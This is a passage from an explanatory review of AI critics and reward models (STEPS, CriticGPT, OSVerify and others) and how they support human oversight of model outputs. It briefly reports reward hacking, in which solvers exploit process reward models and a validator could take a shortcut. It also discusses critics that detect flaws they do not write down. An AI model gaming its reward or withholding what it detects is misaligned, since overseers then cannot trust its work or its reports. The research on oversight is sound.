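These are impressive gains in right answers, but a step can make progress without being correct. If a solver begins Mira's problem with "The change is probably £4", a prover will succeed more often from there, so the guess earns credit although it gives no reason. The researchers accept this and argue that a solver may need trivial or even wrong steps to discover an answer. Their method is well suited to producing right answers, but not arguments that somebody else has to check.

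### Marking passages for a short time

The passages a critic marks can also guide training without becoming a reward. In *STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the solver writes a solution and a program checks the answer. An annotator, which can be another model or the solver itself, then marks the key passages in a right solution or the passages containing errors in a wrong one. The marks cover at most a quarter of the tokens and come with a rough label such as "missed case". A copy of the solver reads the solution along with the label, and training moves the solver's predictions in the marked passages closer to the copy's. This guidance is phased out by training step 40, after which training uses only whether the final answer is right.

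On five tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.5% with this method, compared with 78.8% when trained on final answers alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.4 to 4.9 points. The average was 79.0% before training, and training on final answers alone lowered it, mostly because the score on a science test fell, so part of the method's benefit comes from avoiding that drop. When the solver marked its own work, it averaged 80.7%, and training took only about 2.7% longer.

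The best Qwen3-8B run used key passages from right solutions, so it doesn't show that locating errors helps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did better with error passages, scoring 60.2%, compared with 58.5% with key passages and 57.7% with answers alone. Marking random passages instead of the errors gave worse results, as did guiding every token. Leaving the guidance on throughout training lowered the average to 54.9%. These last comparisons are single runs, but in all of them a little well-placed guidance worked better than the alternative. Stopping the guidance early may also help by leaving the solver little time to learn the annotator's mistakes, though Wang and colleagues don't test this.

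### Scoring groups of actions

For an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing, a single action can be too small a unit to judge. Whether it was right to open a menu may become clear only several clicks later. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, therefore have a critic divide the finished record into groups of consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal. The critic scores each action from 0 to 1 in the light of its group, then scores each group in the light of the whole task. An action's reward is

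action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

A well-executed click that scores 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8 in a fully useful group but only 0.08 in a useless one. Training adds these rewards to the usual outcome signal.

This critic judged actions correctly 81.2% of the time on a fixed test. Accuracy was 75.4% with all actions in one group and 73.4% with fixed windows of five screenshots. In this test, groups that followed the task worked better than one very large group or arbitrary small ones.

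The researchers then trained an agent on 75 tasks in a web browser, a spreadsheet and a presentation program, and tested it on 140 tasks that included those 75:

| Reward | Tasks solved, mean of three tests | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.6% | 2.9 |
| Outcome only | 30.4% | 5.1 |
| Outcome and SeekJudge, a critic of single steps | 31.4% | 5.5 |
| Outcome and grouped actions | 34.5% | 5.7 |

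The 4.1-point lead over outcome rewards is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same trained agent, and the table doesn't show the variation between training runs. The experiment therefore can't establish the ranking, though it is plausible.

On a test of finding wrong actions, the grouped critic caught 57% of them, compared with 31% for SeekJudge running on the same model, but a smaller share of its objections were justified (31% compared with 44%). Shang and colleagues argue that this trade is worthwhile because a missed error can be rewarded and become more common. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) also prioritizes catching errors. It trains critics specifically to stop giving high scores to plausible but wrong steps, and reports that solvers learn better from them.

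### Static scores and training results

Using a critic as the reward in training shows whether a solver will find the errors that the critic misses, and how quickly the solver learns in the meantime. A fixed test measures only whether the critic recognises a given set of errors, and its results often don't match those from training. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, replacing an answer checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained solver by only 0.8 points. One process reward model withstood deliberate attacks on a fixed test but was still hacked in training. A checklist-based judge trained better solvers than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate than those models.

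Training also changes the solutions a critic judges. One critic's true negative rate fell from 68% to 17% as the solutions came from stronger models. That experiment involved no training, but a solver that improves during training would presumably have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of a critic's error rates on the solver's own output, at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of success alongside the reward. Without that trusted measure, reward hacking can look like progress. In one study, rewording a solver's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model.

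Most of these experiments measure success by right answers, so they show whether a critic's reward improves answers but not whether it improves reasoning. Uesato and colleagues are an exception, since people checked the steps behind their trained solvers' right answers. Even *Correct Is Not Enough*, which rewarded reasoning directly, judged its solvers mainly by their results. Testing whether a critic improves reasoning would require experts who had no part in training the critic. They would mark the reasoning behind the solver's right answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

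## Studies of critics working with human reviewers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. They fine-tuned a model to imitate people's critiques, then gave paid reviewers short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and asked them to find as many flaws as they could in each. Some reviewers worked alone. Others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

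With help from model critiques, reviewers found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but reviewers also found more major and critical ones. They edited 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

Reviewers with help might have listed more flaws only because they accepted bad criticisms. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and record what it was. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

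Checking a summary takes ten minutes at most and no special expertise, so the study doesn't show that critiques help people judge work beyond their ability. The model had also learned from the same pool of people as the reviewers, and its critiques may mainly have made them more careful.

### What a model detects but doesn't write

In the same study, Saunders and colleagues tested whether models' critiques include everything the models have detected. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. In one, the model gave only a probability that each answer contained a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged how serious the reported flaw was. For summaries, the probabilities led to better choices, by about the same margin for small and large models. They also led to better choices on a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition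 and reading-comprehension questions.

Saunders and colleagues interpret the gap on summaries as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they don't express. They also mention that the model might instead associate a writer's style with frequent flaws without detecting any particular one, in which case it would have nothing more to report to the reviewer.

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This gives critics that check single steps less to read.

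### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI researchers moved to a harder task, reviewing Python code that ChatGPT had written for users. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into this code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a function that should create n separate lists instead creates n references to a single list, so changing one changes them all. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

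The same programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique described the known bug, missed a serious problem, invented a problem or included a trivial complaint (a nitpick). They also ranked the critiques by overall quality. A reward model was trained to predict these rankings. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, then learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

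Programmers rating two critiques often disagreed about which was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a bug to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because the ratings they learned from were less reliable.

CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, even though ChatGPT made such errors naturally. McAleese and colleagues suggest having models insert the bugs so that they resemble natural errors more closely. The experiments on planted errors described earlier give some reason to doubt that this would be enough.

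The researchers also trained models to judge only whether a program had been tampered with. These models' verdicts weren't a good guide to which bugs critics could find, as they should have been if the models could detect more than critics write down. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A bare verdict is therefore a poor measure of what a model can detect, which weakens the earlier argument that critics don't report everything they can detect.

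### More bugs or fewer false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented error or a nitpick. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + w × number of passages criticised

A larger w favours longer critiques. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. The short critique has the higher total when w is 0.1 (1.2 against 0.9), but the long one does when w is 0.3 (1.9 against 1.6).

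Nobody knows which setting is best for supervising a model. To find out, the researchers would have had to collect human ratings with each setting and train a model on each set of ratings, which was too expensive. For most tests they chose a middle setting, which gave about four comments per critique.

They then compared critiques by programmers alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments. The programmers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of programmers working alone 62.8% of the time, and preferred the critiques of programmers using CriticGPT 60.4% of the time. These figures are too close to show whether adding a person to CriticGPT made the critiques better overall.

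Programmers working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than programmers working alone, and about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer invented errors and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of programmers working alone. They commonly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments, and less often added their own.

CriticGPT also found problems that a first reviewer had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that somebody had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased towards CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it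 had picked out. About three-quarters of its objections didn't lead to a much lower rating.

### When critiques don't improve the judgement

Most of these results count flaws, but for supervision it matters more whether people reach the right verdict. Only one CriticGPT experiment measured this directly. Programmers had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed. They couldn't run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution didn't significantly help them pick the correct one.

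McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage. They had sampled many solutions to get one that passed, but they generated only one critique of each solution, and they used an early version of the critic. Current critics would probably do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who see more flaws judge more accurately.

A critique can also influence people too much. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study in which four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers' scores were 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper can't establish an effect, but we would expect a narrower range if the critique anchored everyone to the same view. In that case, a mistake in the critique could mislead all four people who used it.

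One response is to criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that people judge better with critiques of critiques, including when an AI writes the material they judge. It suggests that each further level of critique shifts people's attention from details to general standards. Its experiments using only models were less encouraging, and it recommends training models to identify critical errors instead of just adding up earlier verdicts.

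### Proposing errors and checking them

In the CriticGPT teams, people had to remove the invented errors themselves. OSVerify, the system from Nie and colleagues that limits how many valid solutions a critic may reject, has a second model do this before an expert sees the solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* compares the design to the way a human referee works, by first suspecting a step and then checking whether it contains a real, fatal error. OSVerify works as follows:

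1. A model splits the solution into two consecutive parts at a natural boundary, then splits each part again. It stops at a set depth, or earlier if a part is too simple to be worth splitting.
2. The proposer looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part. It always sees the full problem and solution, but it concentrates on one part at a time.
3. The validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is fatal, minor or not real.
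4. The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. The solution's score is the largest share of "fatal" votes that any one error receives, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

The standard depth is two, which gives at most seven pieces to examine: the whole solution, its two halves and their four quarters.

Suppose the proposer claims that 6 × 3 is not 18, that step 2 of the pen solution misquotes the offer, and that step 3 takes the discount off every pen. If these claims receive 0, 2 and 15 "fatal" votes out of 16, the solution scores 15/16, or 0.94, and would be rejected at a threshold of 0.9. If the misquoted offer were the only error reported, the solution would score 2/16.

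Nie and colleagues vary the definition of a minor error to suit the readers. For solutions meant to be rigorous Olympiad proofs, they instruct the validator to treat a missing argument as fatal if it is nontrivial and the proof needs it. For research-level proofs, they instruct it to accept a sketch. An unproved lemma is then a minor error as long as the solution states the result it needs and gives a coherent way to prove it, even if a reader couldn't easily fill in the proof.

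The researchers had gpt-oss-120b judge whole solutions and check proposed errors in research-level proofs, to show that checking a proposed error is easier. They measured the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. This was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two sets contain different things and some invented errors may be easy to dismiss. Also, people labeled the solutions, while GPT-6 Astra labeled the proposed errors.

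### How the validator gets its labels

The researchers then trained the validator, leaving the proposer unchanged. Each training example consists of a problem, a solution, a proposed error and a label for whether that error is fatal.

Any error proposed in a valid solution must be minor or not real, so its label is automatic. Errors proposed in a flawed solution are harder to label, because the proposer may report harmless or invented errors along with the fatal one. For flawed solutions, the proposer and the untrained validator see a reference answer and, where available, a grading guide. The validator judges each proposed error five times. The researchers label the error "fatal" if the validator judges it fatal at least three times, and discard it otherwise. They also drop easy examples, which the untrained validator gets right five times out of five.

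This left 1,687 examples, 784 of them with fatal errors. During training, the validator is no longer given the reference answer. It gets a reward of 1 for calling a fatal error fatal, or for calling any other error either minor or not real, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore doesn't train it to distinguish minor errors from invented ones.

In this data, all the "fatal" examples come from flawed solutions and all the others from valid ones, so a validator could earn every reward by judging the solution and ignoring the proposed error. Nie and colleagues don't test for this shortcut, but they do report results without the five-vote screening of errors in flawed solutions. On one test, the share of flawed solutions rejected fell only from 89.6% to 84.8%, so the labels for individual errors seem to have contributed fairly little to the result. Keeping some of the minor and invented errors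 from flawed solutions, labelled as such, would remove the shortcut. The shortcut matters little if the system only has to accept or reject solutions, but a reviewer who relies on the reported error needs that error to be real.

### How many flawed solutions it rejects

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model reads the whole solution 16 times and the score is the share of readings that reject it. The table shows the share of flawed solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones, with gpt-oss-120b in every role.

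| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Putnam100 contains solutions to undergraduate contest problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to 20 research-level problems. OSVerify clearly beat voting on all three tests, and did so again with GPT-5 mini. Pessimistic verification's rule of rejecting a solution after a single objection, applied to 16 readings, discarded too many valid solutions to stay within the 5% limit on either Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval.

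The gain from training is less certain. It was 19 points on Putnam100, 4 on FirstProof-Eval and slightly negative on Hard2Verify, where the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the fatal errors that the proposer had found. All the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official ones from a public archive, while models wrote all the flawed ones, so a validator could learn to tell the two apart by style. More than half of the validator's training examples came from a similar collection of Putnam problems. The official solutions may also have been in gpt-oss-120b's training text. The smaller gain on FirstProof-Eval is probably a better guide to new research problems.

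The share of flawed solutions rejected rose as solutions were split to greater depth, but levelled off at a depth of about two. Many Putnam solutions were too short to split further, while the longer research-level proofs could be split more. Voting didn't improve with more computation. In a separate run on Putnam100, its result went from 41.4% with 16 readings to 39.7% with 64. OSVerify takes a lot of computation, roughly 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, about half of them for the validator. But it rejected more flawed solutions than voting did with the same number of tokens.

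The researchers chose each method's threshold using the same solutions they scored it on, which makes the results look better than a user could expect. The tests are also so small that a single solution can determine the threshold. Putnam100 has 50 valid solutions and FirstProof-Eval has 35, so a 5% limit allows two wrong rejections on the first and one on the second.

They also ran a fairer check, setting the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify, with the untrained validator, rejected 45 of the 58 flawed solutions in Putnam100 (77.6%) and 2 of the 50 valid ones (4%). Voting rejected none, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16, so even a threshold of unanimous rejection would have rejected them. Those readings shared the same mistake, so extra votes wouldn't have helped. The check supports the view that OSVerify's design is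 better than voting, but it doesn't cover the trained validator or research-level problems.

Nie and colleagues also re-examined the labels in Hard2Verify and found that 5 of the 42 solutions labeled valid were flawed, which a human expert confirmed. One solution concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The original markers accepted the solver's claim that every cut must then run all the way across. A wide rectangle on top of two squares is a counterexample, because the cut between the squares stops at the wide rectangle's lower edge.

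### The number of reviews per valid solution

For an expert, the practical question is how many solutions they must read to find a valid one. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, the number of reviews for each valid solution kept is

1 + (1 − p) × (1 − true negative rate) ÷ (p × true positive rate)

The 1 is the valid solution, and the other term is the number of flawed solutions accepted. With the earlier figures (5% of candidates valid, 95% of those accepted), the formula simplifies to 1 + 20 × (1 − true negative rate). On Putnam100, voting accepts 61.6% of the flawed solutions, which gives 1 + 20 × 0.616, or about 13.3 reviews. The table applies the formula to the other results and to a harder case in which only 1% of candidates are valid.

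| Method | Putnam100, 5% valid | FirstProof-Eval, 5% valid | FirstProof-Eval, 1% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Voting | 13.3 | 13.8 | 67.8 |
| OSVerify | 6.9 | 9.4 | 44.8 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 3.1 | 8.5 | 40.3 |

On the contest problems, the trained system would save an expert more than three-quarters of the reviews that voting requires. On the research-level problems, it would save about 40%, and if valid solutions are very rare, the expert would still have to read around 40 candidates to find each one.

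Counting reviews probably understates the remaining work. The formula treats all reviews as equally long, but the flawed solutions that get past a critic are likely to be the most convincing, which take longest to refute. On the other hand, a list of suspected errors could speed up each review. Nie and colleagues didn't measure how long experts took, with or without OSVerify's comments.

### Use on new mathematics

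For research mathematics, the team replaced gpt-oss-120b with leading commercial models. Human experts confirmed the mistakes that OSVerify found in the 11 OpenAI preprints mentioned at the start. The main conclusions held after revision, so identifying the specific errors was useful, while a bare "reject" would have been misleading. OSVerify also found mistakes in papers that journals were considering or had already published, and their authors made revisions.

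These finds are valuable, but Nie and colleagues don't report how many objections the experts had to read to find the real ones, or how many mistakes OSVerify missed.

The team also used OSVerify to check the work of an automated problem solver. The two systems together proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that predicts links between two kinds of quantity in number theory. OSVerify accepted the final proofs, and experts confirmed them. The team did not compare this result with the solver working alone, so it is unclear how much OSVerify contributed.

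OSVerify made a more identifiable contribution to a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for over 50 years. It found a mistake in an early draft that human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. Shurui Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, worked on this paper and on the Langlands proofs, so a specialist was available to judge the system's objections. A less expert user would not have that help.

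*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent for open mathematical problems in which a critic reviews successive drafts, and gives examples of critics disagreeing with human referees. On one problem, the critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted an incomplete solution at seven stages. A fresh critic that had not seen those drafts rejected it every time, and the referees agreed with the fresh critic. On another problem, the critic rejected every draft of a solution that the referees considered correct, needing only minor revisions.

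The opposite mistake was harder to prevent. A critic accepted a proof, but the referees later rejected it because it relied on a technical claim that the cited papers didn't prove. GPT-5.5 Pro partly identified the weak point when the researchers showed it this proof, but it asked only for minor revisions. It didn't recognise that the missing argument was substantial until it had seen a human solution.
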